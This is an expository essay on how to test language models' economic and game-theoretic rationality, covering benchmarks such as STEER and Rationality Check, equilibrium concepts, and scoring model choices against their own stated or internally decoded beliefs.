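The examiner can also change the payoffs. If Up earned 0 against Right instead of −100, it would be the better choice as long as the chance of a mistake was below 20%. It would help to calculate this threshold for every iterated-elimination question and discard those where it is very low.

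### STEER

*STEER* was the first broad attempt to build a test of this kind for language models. Raman and colleagues divided economic rationality into 64 abilities, which they called elements, and wrote question templates for 49 of them. GPT-4 Turbo turned the templates into 24,500 multiple-choice questions. The researchers checked a tenth of these by hand and judged 98.5% of that sample valid.

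They tested only questions with a well-defined rational answer. When a game had no such answer, they asked for something specific, such as a strategy that belongs to a Nash equilibrium. The elements for one-shot games start with reading a payoff from a table, then cover best response, dominant actions, dominated actions, iterated elimination and equilibrium. Other elements cover games with several moves, repeated games, and games in which players are unsure about each other's payoffs.

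Some answers still depend on assumptions about preferences. One question offers a choice between a certain $10,000 and a 50% chance of $25,000. Raman and colleagues assume that the agent values money in proportion to its amount, which makes the gamble the correct choice. They say they chose this standard because it is easy to understand, not because it is always right. Another question asks what a player should do when offered $30 out of $100, if rejecting the offer leaves both players with nothing. Accepting is the only rational answer if the player cares only about money, but, as Weibull argued, many people care about other things too.

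Raman and colleagues also drew a graph of which abilities depend on which. For example, iterated elimination in a game with two actions each requires a system to read the payoff table, understand that others can have false beliefs, find best responses and spot dominated actions. An examiner can check these simpler abilities to find out why a system fails at iterated elimination. A system that succeeds at it but fails at the simpler abilities may do badly when the same problem appears in a different form. A robustness measure adds up the gaps between a system's score on an ability and its scores on any prerequisites where it did worse.

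Models did better at finding equilibria than at iterated elimination, which the graph lists as a prerequisite for finding equilibria. Raman and colleagues concluded that the test's equilibrium questions included too few games that iterated elimination can solve.

The researchers tested 14 models, from Llama 7B to GPT-4 Turbo. Those with fewer than 40 billion parameters did not reliably beat guessing. GPT-4 Turbo did best overall, answering 64% of questions correctly. It did very well on questions up to grade 5 on the researchers' difficulty scale, including those on dominant actions. From grade 9, where the best-response questions were, it did no better than guessing. On a normalised scale where zero means guessing, it scored −0.121 on best response and 0.067 on iterated elimination.

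These scores come from models that were not asked to explain their reasoning before answering. Asking for an explanation generally improved scores, though mostly on the easier questions. Raman and colleagues describe their results as lower bounds on what the models could do.

### A problem with the scoring formula

The normalised score is meant to make questions with different numbers of options comparable. Raman and colleagues define it as a model's accuracy minus the accuracy of guessing, divided by the accuracy of guessing, and say it falls between −1 and 1. That range is correct for questions with two options, but with four options guessing is right 25% of the time, so a perfect model would score (1 − 0.25)/0.25 = 3. The version published at the ICML conference has the same formula and stated range.

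The researchers may have used a different formula from the one they printed. They describe GPT-4 Turbo's overall score of 0.33 as closing a third of the gap between guessing and perfect answers. This fits a formula that divides by one minus the accuracy of guessing, so that a perfect model scores 1 regardless of the number of options.

Both formulas give a negative score exactly when a model does worse than guessing, so the finding about best response doesn't depend on which one the paper used, though the size of the shortfall does. On four-option questions, a score of −0.121 would mean 22% of answers were correct under the printed formula and 16% under the other.

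### STEER-ME and the use of answer options

*STEER-ME* (Raman, Lundy and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to non-strategic economics, where each agent is too small to affect the market. A small farm choosing between wheat and corn can take prices as given, whereas a phone manufacturer may have to consider how its competitors will respond. The newer benchmark has 58 elements. A right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer to a question with n options loses 1/(n − 1).

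Of the 27 models tested, OpenAI's o1-preview was the most accurate on the 13 elements it attempted. Other models often reached the right answer by plugging each option into the formulas in the question. GPT-4o got 33.2% of profit maximisation questions right when given the options before reasoning and 27.1% when given them only afterwards, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

In a game with two or three actions, checking each one is a good way to find a best response. But a question about the second-price auction should ask for a number, because options of 60, 70 and 80 would make the item's value of 70 stand out.

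*STEER-ME* also found that models often solved a more familiar problem than the one in the question. The bidders who tried to keep a profit margin in Zhu's auctions seem to have made the same kind of mistake. An examiner can test for this mistake by asking about two similar games with different answers, such as an auction where the winner pays its own bid and one where it pays the second-highest bid.

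### Newer models

Newer models are much better at simple questions of this kind. The recent models tested by Tewolde and colleagues almost always chose the dominant action in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The more capable models tested by Zhu and colleagues, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, already bid close to their values. These models explained why bidding their values is safe in 45% of their plans, compared with 2.7% for the four weaker models. In *GT-HarmBench* (2026), frontier models very accurately identified the type of game they were in.

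Models can still fail on large payoff tables. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on games with two or three actions per player. Researchers then hid three-action games inside twelve-action tables. When iterated elimination could remove all the added actions, models trained on solved examples found a near-equilibrium strategy 95% of the time. These models failed when the added actions were random, and they succeeded on only 7% of genuine twelve-action games.

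The models may have learned something like iterated elimination, or the added actions may have had payoffs low enough to ignore. Examiners should use unfamiliar payoffs and action names, since a model may have memorised the answers to famous games.

### Computing without forecasting

All these questions are useful because a wrong answer is hard to excuse. If a system understands the payoffs and accepts the goal, but offers a budget product against a rival that has already committed to one, no belief about the rival can justify its choice. Such a system is unlikely to do well when it also has to guess what the rival will do.

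We learn less from a right answer to these questions, because the system never has to form its own expectation from evidence about the opponent. A best-response question states what to expect, while in a dominance question the best choice is the same whatever the opponent does. Iterated elimination requires a prediction, but the system can get it by applying a fixed rule to the payoffs. In *InfoBid* (2025), language models with full information bid exactly their values in second-price auctions without any apparent reasoning about their competitors, which the task didn't require. The researchers suggested switching to auctions where winners pay their own bids, so that a good bid depends on what others are likely to do.

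In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of task more directly. They had language models play newly generated betting games against fixed programs, and told the models the program's strategy in only some matches. Knowing the strategy turns the task into a complicated best-response question, and it raised the models' results by about 0.7 chips per game. Not all of this difference reflects poor forecasting, because even a perfect forecaster would gain something from being told the strategy. But a test made up only of best-response questions could not measure the difference.

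## When equilibrium is the right answer

If a question doesn't state what the rival will do and no action is dominant, an examiner needs a forecast of the rival's action to mark the choice. Nash equilibrium is a popular forecast. For example, *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) scored language models on how close their play came to equilibrium in each of six games.

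Judging a system by whether it plays the equilibrium is fair only if a rational player in its position would expect equilibrium play from the others. In most one-shot games against a stranger, the player has no reason to expect it.

### What rationality alone requires

Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, independently worked out what players can conclude from a game and from each other's rationality. Both arrived at the idea that an action is rationalizable if a player can justify it with a belief about what the opponent will do, justify that belief with another about what the opponent expects, and so on indefinitely, without ever assuming that anyone chooses irrationally.

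This is why both products are rationalizable in the two-seller game. A seller could justify offering premium by predicting that the rival will offer budget. The rival would offer budget if it expected the seller to offer premium, and it would expect that if it thought the seller was predicting budget, and so on. The same argument works for budget with the products swapped. If both sellers offer premium, they earn nothing and both forecasts were wrong, but neither seller made a mistake in reasoning.

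A player may have good reasons to depart from equilibrium even when a game has only one. Bernheim gives a game with four actions per player. In its only equilibrium, both players choose their second action and get 3 each. Each player's first and third actions are also rationalizable. If the players use only those two and outguess each other equally often, they average 3.5 each, so both would prefer to rule out the equilibrium.

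Brandenburger and Dekel (1987), in *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria*, describe rationalizability as the result of common knowledge of the game and the players' rationality, "and nothing more". Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. So even if the examiner tells a system in the prompt that its opponent is rational, knows the system is rational, and so on, the examiner can mark an action wrong only if it isn't rationalizable.

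### When beliefs form an equilibrium

Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, ask what else the players would have to know to reach an equilibrium. They first note that if all players are rational and each knows its own payoffs and what the others will do, their actions form an equilibrium, which follows directly from the definition.

Players who move at the same time usually don't know each other's actions, so the main results concern their beliefs, which Aumann and Brandenburger call conjectures. Their theorem for two players has three premises:

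1. Each player knows both players' payoffs.
2. Both players are rational, and each knows that the other is.
3. Each player knows the other's conjecture, meaning the probabilities that the other gives to its possible actions.

Here, to "know" something means to assign it probability 1. If the premises hold, the two players' conjectures form a Nash equilibrium. Each player's mixed strategy represents the other player's beliefs about what that player will do, so neither has to randomise.

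The rival knows the seller's payoffs and conjecture, and knows that the seller is rational, so any action the rival thinks the seller might choose must be a best response to the seller's conjecture. The same argument works with the players swapped. Each conjecture therefore gives positive probability only to best responses to the other, which is what an equilibrium requires.

Suppose, for example, that the rival thinks the seller is 80% likely to offer premium. Both premium and budget must then be best responses for the seller, which is true only if the seller thinks the rival is exactly 50% likely to offer budget. Since the seller is also unsure about the rival, both products must be best responses for the rival too. That requires the rival's belief to be 50%, not 80%. The premises leave three possibilities, which match the game's three equilibria. Both sellers may hold 50:50 beliefs, both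 may be certain that the seller will offer premium and the rival budget, or both may be certain of the reverse.

The theorem is about beliefs, not actions. If each seller thinks the other is equally likely to choose either product, each can rationally choose either one, and both may choose premium. So even an examiner who was sure that all three premises held would need to know what the sellers believed about each other before marking either choice wrong.

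Aumann and Brandenburger show that the theorem fails if any premise is dropped. They also point out that players can "blunder" into an equilibrium without knowing much, so a system that plays an equilibrium strategy may not have chosen it by reasoning.

### Three or more players

With more than two players, the same premises are not enough. Two players may disagree about what a third will do, which leaves the third player's mixed strategy unclear. Even if they agree, their beliefs may not form an equilibrium.

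Aumann and Brandenburger illustrate this with a game in which Rowena and Colin play Matching Pennies while Matt decides whether to bet on the result. Matt can take a certain payoff of 2, or a bet that pays 3 if the coins match and nothing if they don't. In the only equilibrium, Rowena and Colin each show heads half the time. The coins then match half the time, so the bet is worth 1.5 on average and Matt should take the 2.

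Now suppose Matt believes there is a 75% chance that the coins will match, though he still thinks each coin is equally likely to show heads or tails. He agrees with Colin about what Rowena will do and with Rowena about what Colin will do. But the bet is now worth 2.25 to him, so he rationally takes it, and the players' beliefs about one another do not form an equilibrium.

To exclude such cases, the theorem for three or more players adds two requirements. The players must have a common prior, meaning that their probabilities differ only because they have different information. Their conjectures must also be common knowledge, whereas the two-player theorem only requires each player to know the other's conjecture.

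Theorists disagree about whether a player like Matt may expect his opponents' choices to be correlated when they choose separately. Hillas and Kohlberg (1996), in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, argue that he may, because if he is unsure how rational people tend to play a game, one person's choice is evidence about what another will do. This argument seems even stronger if the two opponents are copies of the same language model, since they are likely to have similar habits.

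### What a prompt can supply

A typical prompt for a one-shot game can meet the first two premises of the two-player theorem by listing everyone's payoffs and stating that both players are rational and know this about each other. But it usually doesn't specify what the opponent expects the system to do, or what the opponent thinks the system expects. Without the third premise, the examiner can only use rationalizability as the standard, which permits both products in the two-seller game.

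Aumann and Brandenburger think that people sometimes know each other's conjectures. Their example is a car buyer who knows what statistics the salesman has on how customers bargain, and so knows what he expects of her. They say they don't want to make too much of this example. The theorem also requires the salesman to know what she expects of him.

An examiner could try to supply the missing premise by telling each seller what the other believes. But if the examiner tells a system that its rival assigns an 80% probability to the system choosing premium, the premises contradict each other, as we saw above. If the stated beliefs instead form an equilibrium, the examiner has told the system what to expect from its rival, and the question becomes a best-response question.

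### Guessing two thirds of the average

In a guessing game that economists also call a beauty contest, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to a target of two thirds of the average wins. The average can't be above 100, so the target can't be above 66.7, and it makes no sense to guess higher than that. If nobody guesses above 66.7, the target can't be above 44.4. Repeating the argument lowers the limit to 29.6, then 19.8, and eventually to 0, so in equilibrium everyone picks 0.

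But real groups don't usually guess 0. The Danish newspaper Politiken ran a contest in 2005 with 19,196 entrants, and their guesses averaged about 33. In a group that large, one person's guess hardly affects the average, so the best guess was about 22. A system that predicted the crowd correctly and answered 22 would get a low mark from an examiner who used the equilibrium as the answer key.

Using iterated elimination as the answer key would not help, because it also leads to 0. A guess of 22 survives the first three steps and is eliminated at the fourth, so to reject it a player must believe that almost everyone else has reasoned through nearly as many steps.

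The number of players also matters. With two players, the target is a third of the sum of their guesses, which is always closer to the lower guess, so 0 never does worse than any other guess. With three or more, the best guess depends on what the others are likely to guess. Zhou and colleagues used the two-player version, so their answer key of 0 is much safer than it would be in a large group.

*Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) tested whether people's guesses depend on who their opponents are. Seventy-two students played several versions of the game for money, including a three-player version with a £3 prize. Each student played this version against two other students and later against ChatGPT and Claude, with no feedback in between.

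The students guessed 29 on average against other students and 23 against the language models. The share who guessed 0 rose from 4.2% to 15.3%. Of the 11 students who guessed 0 against the models, six said the models could reason their way to 0, and four expected the models to cooperate so everyone could share the prize.

Some of the change may have come from practice, because the students always faced the models last. In one of the four sessions, the three-player game against humans was the first game they played. When Barak and Costa-Gomes left that session out, the average difference fell from 6 points to 4.1 and was no longer statistically significant. Guesses of 0 still rose by about as much, from 5.6% against humans to 16.7% against the models, but the evidence was weaker because there were fewer students.

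GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 both guessed 50. The students who expected them to guess 0 were badly wrong but won anyway. If one player guesses 0 and the others guess 50, the target is 22.2, which is closer to 0 than to 50. Any guess below 50 would have won. These models are several generations old, so their guesses are weak evidence of how a current model would play.

In both two-player versions of the game, 0 is the best guess, but only 16 of the 72 students chose it even once. A system that predicts human opponents will guess 0 in a larger group is therefore likely to be wrong.

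### Stag hunts and multiple equilibria

Some games have several equilibria, and an examiner who wants a single right answer has to choose one. In a stag hunt, two hunters each decide whether to go after a stag, which they can only catch together, or a hare, which either can catch alone:

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4 | 0 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3 | 3 |

It is an equilibrium for both hunters to hunt stag, and also for both to hunt hare. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each hunts stag three quarters of the time. If a hunter thinks the other will hunt stag with probability p, hunting stag has an expected payoff of 4p and hunting hare has a payoff of 3. Stag is therefore the better choice only if p is above 3/4.

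Rational hunters may not reach the stag equilibrium even if both know they would be better off hunting stag together. A hunter who is 70% confident that the other will hunt stag expects only 2.8 from stag, and should hunt hare instead.

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed another standard, called risk dominance. In a symmetric game with two actions, like this one, the risk-dominant action is the one with the higher expected payoff against an opponent who is equally likely to choose either. Hare is risk-dominant here because its expected payoff is 3, while stag's is 2. If a caught stag were worth 7 instead of 4, stag's expected payoff would be 3.5, and stag would meet both standards.

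Players may also coordinate on what the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point, an option that stands out to everyone. Bernheim discusses Schelling's example of two people who have to meet in New York but haven't agreed on a place. Two locals tend to go to Grand Central Station and two tourists to the Empire State Building. If a local has to meet a tourist, and each knows the other's habit, neither place is the obvious choice.

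The stag equilibrium may stand out because it is best for everyone, but a cautious group may find the hare equilibrium just as natural. Hillas and Kohlberg note that which one is more likely depends on whether players tend to play safe or to coordinate on efficient outcomes. Logic alone can't settle this, so a system needs evidence about the kind of player it is facing. Bernheim similarly regards any rule that always selects a single equilibrium as a hypothesis about psychology, not as part of what it means to be rational.

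### Scoring the efficient equilibrium as rational

Zhou and colleagues included a stag hunt in a part of their benchmark that measures "collective rationality". Two copies of a model played ten rounds and could see earlier results. Each player earned 10 if both hunted stag and 5 if both played safe. If they chose differently, the stag hunter earned 1 and the safe player 8.

The researchers expected rational players to choose the efficient equilibrium and scored players by how close their payoffs came to the maximum. A payoff of 10 scores 1, a payoff of 1 scores 0, and a payoff of 5 scores 4/9.

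There is a reasonable case for this scoring. In a single round, stag is the better choice only if the other player is more than two-thirds likely to hunt it. But with ten rounds, taking a chance early can be worthwhile. Suppose the partner will either play safe throughout or switch to stag in the second round after seeing the player try it in the first. A player who tries stag for two rounds, and gives up if the partner hasn't switched, loses 8 points if the partner never switches and gains 41 if it does. Trying stag is therefore worthwhile if the chance of the partner switching is above about 16%, so a pair that plays safe for all ten rounds has probably missed an opportunity.

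The scoring also suits tests of how well a group of agents does together. A company that plans to deploy many copies of one model, for example, will care whether they can reach the outcome that is best for all of them.

But the score is a seriously flawed measure of each player's rationality because it depends on what the partner does. If one player hunts stag and the other plays safe, the first scores 0 and the second scores 0.78, even if both acted sensibly on the evidence they had. Each model was also told in the prompt that it was playing against another human. A model that expected humans to be cautious might play safe for good reason, and then lose points because its actual partner, a copy of itself, did the same.

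The benchmark's battle of the sexes has a different problem. Like the two-seller game, it has two equilibria, and each player prefers a different one. The players earn 10 and 7 in one and 7 and 10 in the other. Zhou and colleagues describe alternating between them as the best strategy and report that most models failed to do so. Alternating is fairer, but a pair that always plays the same equilibrium earns the same average of 8.5 per player.

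The part of the benchmark that scores models against equilibrium can also penalise good play. In its ten-round prisoner's dilemma, the score is the share of rounds in which a model defects, because defecting every time is the equilibrium. In each round, both players get 40 points if they cooperate and 25 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 50 and the other gets 12. Against an opponent that starts by cooperating and then copies the player's previous move, defecting in every round earns 275 points and a perfect rationality score, while cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the last earns 410 points and a rationality score of 0.1.

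Zhou and colleagues found that most of the models were less rational than humans in the games scored against equilibrium, and more rational than humans in the games scored by efficiency. They took the poor results in the first group as a sign that the games were too complex for the models. Another possible explanation is that the models were inclined to cooperate, which lowers the score in most of the games scored against equilibrium and raises it in several of the others. We can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is right.

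### Where equilibrium works as an answer key

In 2000, the philosopher Mathias Risse reviewed the usual arguments for Nash equilibrium and concluded that they all "either fail entirely or have a very limited scope" (quoted in Frahm 2016, *Cognizance vs. Ignorance in Aumann's Model of Strategic Conflict*). An argument with a limited scope can still justify scoring equilibrium play as correct, as long as the test uses only games within that scope.

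#### Two-player zero-sum games

The case for playing an equilibrium strategy is strongest in two-player zero-sum games. There, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a certain average payoff whatever the opponent does, and no other strategy can guarantee more. In Matching Pennies, a player who picks heads or tails at random with equal probability breaks even on average against any opponent, even one who knows the strategy, without having to predict the opponent's choices.

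Having several equilibria is not a problem in these games either. Each player gets the same payoff in every equilibrium, and any equilibrium strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other.

The equilibrium strategy is the safest, but it isn't always the most profitable. Against an opponent who shows heads 70% of the time, a player who wins when the coins match can earn an average of 40 cents per round by always showing heads, while the equilibrium strategy only breaks even. An examiner can fairly use equilibrium to judge whether a system protects itself against a strong or unknown opponent, but shouldn't penalise it for exploiting a weakness it has good evidence for.

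The guarantee doesn't extend to games with more than two players or games where the players share some interests. In some of those games, a cautious strategy guarantees a higher payoff than the equilibrium strategy does.

#### Agreements and recommendations

Players may have a reason to expect a particular equilibrium if they have talked beforehand or received the same advice. Hillas and Kohlberg trace the idea of advice to von Neumann and Morgenstern, who imagined game theorists telling each player what to do. Players who expect everyone else to follow the advice will all want to follow it only if it is an equilibrium.

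For example, a trade association might publicly recommend that the first seller offer a premium product and the second a budget one. If each seller expects the other to comply, it should comply too, and an examiner can mark the opposite choice wrong. Recommending that both offer premium products wouldn't work, because each seller would want to switch to budget if it expected the other to comply.

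The recommendation can also depend on chance. If both sellers see a coin toss and agree that the first gets premium on heads and the second on tails, each averages 3.5, compared with 2 when they randomise separately. Game theorists call this kind of arrangement a correlated equilibrium.

Agreements are less reliable when a player wants the same promise from the other no matter what it plans to do itself. Hillas and Kohlberg mention that Aumann raised difficulties with pre-play agreements in 1990, and this is one of them. In the stag hunt that Zhou and colleagues used, a player who intends to play safe earns 8 if the other hunts stag and 5 if the other also plays safe, so it would agree to hunt stag and then break its word. In the two-seller game, by contrast, a seller who plans to offer budget has no reason to claim that it will offer premium, since that might lead the rival to offer budget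 too.

#### Experience

A population of players may settle into an equilibrium over time. Bernheim objects that players who know they will meet again are playing one larger game, and needn't reach an equilibrium of the original game. Hillas and Kohlberg describe a version that avoids this objection, in which players meet new opponents each time and know how others have played. If those past choices form an equilibrium, a newcomer who expects them to continue has no reason to depart from them.

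An examiner who relies on this defence should show the system the record of past play. The examiner can then base the answer key on that record, whether or not the population has reached equilibrium. If 70% of past rivals offered budget and the next rival comes from the same population, premium is the better choice.

#### Asking for an equilibrium

Finally, an examiner can ask the system to find a Nash equilibrium instead of asking what it would do. Some questions in *STEER* do this. The answer then follows from the definition of a Nash equilibrium, so the examiner doesn't need to assume anything about the opponent. If there are several equilibria, the examiner should accept any of them unless the question specifies one.

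An answer to such a question is easy to check by testing whether any player could gain by switching to another action. Finding an equilibrium can be much harder. Efficient methods exist for two-player zero-sum games. For two-player games in general, computer scientists have proved that the problem is as hard as any in a class called PPAD, and they widely believe that no efficient method exists for that class. In a large game, a system may therefore fail to find an equilibrium simply because it has too little time or computing power. Its opponents probably face the same limits, which is another reason for it not to expect equilibrium play from them.

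## Scoring choices against the AI's own beliefs

An examiner who has no reason to expect equilibrium play can ask the system what it expects the other player to do, then check whether its action is a best response to that expectation. This works even in the two-seller game, where equilibrium rules out neither product, because the examiner doesn't have to decide what a rational seller should expect.

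### Forecasts, choices and earnings

Suppose an AI system says there is a 70% chance that its rival will go budget, and then goes budget itself. By its own forecast, budget has an expected value of 1.6 and premium has an expected value of 2.8, so the system has given up 1.2. The examiner can mark this choice wrong without knowing anything about the rival.

If rivals actually go budget only 30% of the time, the system makes two mistakes that cancel out: its belief is inaccurate, and its action doesn't fit that belief. It averages 2.4 instead of 1.2, so a developer who looked only at earnings would see no problem. But if rivals started going budget 70% of the time, the system's forecast would become correct and its choice would lose money.

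It also helps to record how much expected payoff an inconsistent choice loses. If a seller believes the rival will go budget with probability q, choosing premium has an expected payoff 6q − 3 higher than choosing budget. A seller who goes budget therefore loses 1.2 if it put the probability at 70%, but 0.06 if it put it at 51%. The seller who said 51% may just have rounded its forecast, but pass-or-fail scoring would fail both.

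### How well people follow their own forecasts

Economists have run this kind of test on people for decades. In *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008) had people play 14 one-shot games with three actions per player and asked them how likely their opponents were to choose each action. On average, people failed to best-respond to their own stated beliefs in almost half of the games, compared with about two thirds for someone choosing at random.

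Players' stated beliefs showed deeper strategic thinking than their actions. A player might predict that her opponent will respond sensibly to the payoffs, but then choose as if the opponent were picking at random. Careless choices alone do not seem to explain the mismatch. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker fitted a statistical model that allowed for random errors and still rejected the idea that people's actions and statements came from the same beliefs.

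People best-respond to their own beliefs more often in simpler games. *Equilibrium play and best response to (stated) beliefs in normal form games* (Rey-Biel, 2009) found that 67.2% of actions in ten three-action games were best responses to stated beliefs. Colman, Kölle and colleagues (2019) tried to improve consistency by giving people a structured way to deliberate, but only just over half of their choices were best responses. Allowing for people's attitudes to risk and their concern for the other player raised the figure very little, so using the wrong payoffs probably doesn't explain the inconsistency.

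Another explanation is that people often have no settled belief to report. In *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?*, Wolff and Folli (2024) gave 55 people a series of tasks in which they chose one of four boxes and won €7 if a randomly selected earlier participant had chosen a different one. The best choice is the box the earlier participant is least likely to have chosen. About 68% of choices were best responses to the beliefs people stated afterwards, compared with 25% for random choice. In a further experiment, Wolff and Folli asked people to state the same belief again after a seven-second pause, and they often gave a different answer despite having no new information.

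Wolff and Folli suggest that people have a range of plausible probabilities in mind and draw one from it each time they need it. A seller whose estimate varies between 40% and 70% may be thinking of 45% when she chooses budget and 65% when somebody asks for her forecast. She then looks inconsistent even though she acted sensibly on what she thought at the time. Showing people more data about past choices did not make them more consistent on average. Wolff and Folli explain that data that contradict someone's first impression can leave them less sure.

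A language model may also give different answers to the same question, since developers usually run these models with some randomness in the choice of words. An examiner can ask for the forecast several times in fresh conversations. If the answers fall on both sides of 50%, a mismatch between a forecast and one action in the two-seller game is weak evidence of bad reasoning.

### How to ask for a belief

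The examiner should ask for the probability of each action the rival might take, not just the most likely one. Suppose the 4 in the two-seller table were an 8, and a seller thinks there is a 40% chance that the rival will go budget. The seller should then go premium, which has an expected payoff of 3.2, compared with 2.2 for budget. But if the examiner asks only for the rival's most likely action, the seller will say that the rival will go premium. An examiner who treats that answer as certain would mark budget as the best response and penalise the seller for correctly choosing premium.

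The examiner also has to decide when to ask a language model for its forecast. Asking before the model chooses, in the same conversation, tests whether it can use an explicit forecast, but seeing the forecast may help it play better than it would have without the question. If the model chooses first, it may make up a forecast that justifies its choice.

The order of the tasks seems to have a modest effect on people. In *Stated Second and First Order Beliefs and Decisions in Normal-Form Games* (2001), Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker described experiments that varied the order for this reason. In their 2008 results, stating beliefs mostly had no significant effect on later actions. Wolff and Folli report a best-response rate of 52%, or 59% when people stated their beliefs first. Some other experimenters have found that asking for beliefs changes how people play.

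With a language model, the examiner can avoid the problem by asking for the action and the forecast in separate conversations, so that neither answer can influence the other. Both prompts must describe the opponent in the same way, or the model may reasonably give answers about two different opponents. Separate conversations seem best for measuring how a model ordinarily behaves. A second version that shows the model its forecast before it acts would show whether a model that fails the first can best-respond with its forecast in view.

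### Rewarding honest forecasts

Experimenters who pay people for their forecasts have to choose the payment rule carefully, because some rules reward exaggeration. Suppose a seller believes there is a 70% chance that the rival will go budget, and her reward is the probability she gave to whichever outcome occurs. If she reports 70%, her expected reward is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If she reports 100%, it is 0.70.

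A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster who wants the highest expected reward can do no better than to report her true belief. The best-known example is the quadratic scoring rule. If the seller reports a probability r that the rival will go budget, she gets 1 − (1 − r)² if the rival goes budget and 1 − r² if it goes premium. If her true belief is q, her expected reward is:

1 − q(1 − r)² − (1 − q)r² = 1 − q(1 − q) − (r − q)²

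Only the last term depends on her report. It lowers her expected reward by the square of the gap between her report and her belief, so she does best by setting r equal to q. If her belief is 70%, her expected reward is 0.79 for reporting 70%, 0.75 for reporting 50% and 0.70 for reporting 100%.

The proof assumes that she cares only about her average reward. A cautious person might report something closer to 50% to make her payment steadier. To avoid this, Wolff and Folli used the quadratic score to set how many lottery tickets each person received for a €7 prize. A better score then raises the chance of winning but doesn't change the prize.

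Wolff and Folli also paid people for their choice in one round and their forecast in another. If both payments depended on the same round, a seller who chose premium, and so needed her rival to choose budget, could insure herself by forecasting that the rival would choose premium.

Language models aren't paid for their forecasts, but a tester can describe the quadratic scoring rule to a model and tell it to maximise its score. This works only if the model adopts that goal. The rule is still a good way to grade forecasts, because a model can't expect to raise its grade by exaggerating.

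### Beliefs about hidden cards

In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair checked the beliefs and actions of three small language models (12 to 14 billion parameters each). The models played five two-player zero-sum games with hidden information: two simplified forms of poker, a bidding game called Goofspiel, Liar's Dice, and Dark Hex, a board game in which players can't see each other's pieces. Their opponents were a program that always bet, one trained by playing against itself, an equilibrium player, and a program designed to play the best response to an equilibrium player.

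After each action, the researchers used a separate call to ask the model for its beliefs about what the opponent was hiding, such as a card. In that call, the model saw the same game situation but not the action it had chosen.

The model's answer was compared with the equilibrium posterior, the belief that follows from Bayes' rule if the opponent plays an equilibrium strategy. Suppose an opponent is equally likely to hold a high or a low card, and in equilibrium it always bets with a high card and bets one time in three with a low card. When it bets, the chance that it has a high card is 1/(1 + 1/3), or 75%. But if the opponent is a program that always bets, a bet gives no information about its card, and the true chance is still 50%. A model that correctly answered 50% would be 0.25 away from the equilibrium posterior.

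To score the actions, the researchers checked whether each was a best response to the model's stated belief, assuming equilibrium play for the rest of the game. These were the average results:

| Model | Distance of stated belief from reference | Distance of a belief that never changes | Share of best responses | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5 14B** | 0.250 | 0.175 | 0.528 | 0.376 |
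| **OLMo 2 13B** | 0.283 | 0.180 | 0.390 | 0.361 |
| **Mistral Nemo 12B** | 0.288 | 0.167 | 0.431 | 0.375 |

By this measure, all three models had less accurate beliefs than an agent that formed the correct belief at its first decision in each hand and then ignored everything the opponent did. The averages also make the models look better because they include first decisions, where repeating the odds from the deal is often correct. On later decisions, the models' beliefs were 0.42 to 0.43 from the reference, about as far from it as beliefs that never changed.

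The share of best responses is meaningful only in comparison with the chance column, because a random action was a best response half the time in the simplest poker game but only 12% of the time in Liar's Dice, which offers many more actions. OLMo's 39% is barely better than random choice, so it is weak evidence that its choices were even partly consistent with its beliefs.

Even agreement above chance can be a coincidence. If a model always bets and always gives the same forecast, its bets will match its forecasts either every time or never, depending on the payoffs. Kingston and colleagues therefore withheld a belief score if the model chose the same action and stated the same belief throughout a set of situations in which the reference belief changed. They also withheld it if the model never faced two different situations that offered the same actions, if there were fewer than 30 usable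 decisions, or if the reference belief was faulty. These rules removed 57 of the 180 belief scores, all in Goofspiel and Dark Hex.

The rule did not exclude every case where the model's stated belief varied but its action did not. For example, in the larger poker game, Mistral always took the same action when it had the same options, regardless of its cards. The researchers therefore separately analyzed the pairings of game and opponent where the model's action responded to the situation in more than half of its decisions. In these pairings, Qwen scored 19 percentage points above chance, Mistral scored 17 points above, and OLMo scored 4 points below.

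The mismatches may have come partly from the prompts. When the researchers asked for the model's belief, they told it to assume an opponent with no weaknesses to exploit, but when they asked for its action, they didn't describe the opponent. They plan to repeat the test with matching prompts. They also didn't test any models that reason at length before answering, so the results are weak evidence about the best current systems.

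### Beliefs decoded from internal activity

A model may state its beliefs inaccurately. Sobotka and colleagues compared models' stated beliefs with those decoded from their internal activity. In their main test, a model played a game with two actions per player and randomly generated payoffs, against an opponent that always used the same mixed strategy. The model could see up to 30 past rounds. The researchers asked it how likely the opponent was to choose each action, and compared its answer with a readout of its internal activity just before it chose an action.

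Sobotka and colleagues tested five hidden facts across three kinds of game, and the decoded beliefs were more accurate than the stated ones for four of them. The exception was a secret word in a social deduction game, which required a different and weaker kind of readout.

Acting on the decoded beliefs would nearly always have raised payoffs. Doing so would have given Llama 3.1 70B 96.2% of what it could have gained by knowing the opponent's exact strategy. Its actual play covered only 34.4% of the distance from random choice to the best possible play.

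There is another reason to doubt that all of this information counts as belief. A simple baseline that used only the payoffs and the visible history predicted the opponent's strategy almost as well as the readout did, so the readout may have recovered little more than a tally of past moves. But the baseline did no better than chance at identifying the game's equilibrium or the opponent's type. The readout did well above chance on both, so the models had done some processing of their own for these.

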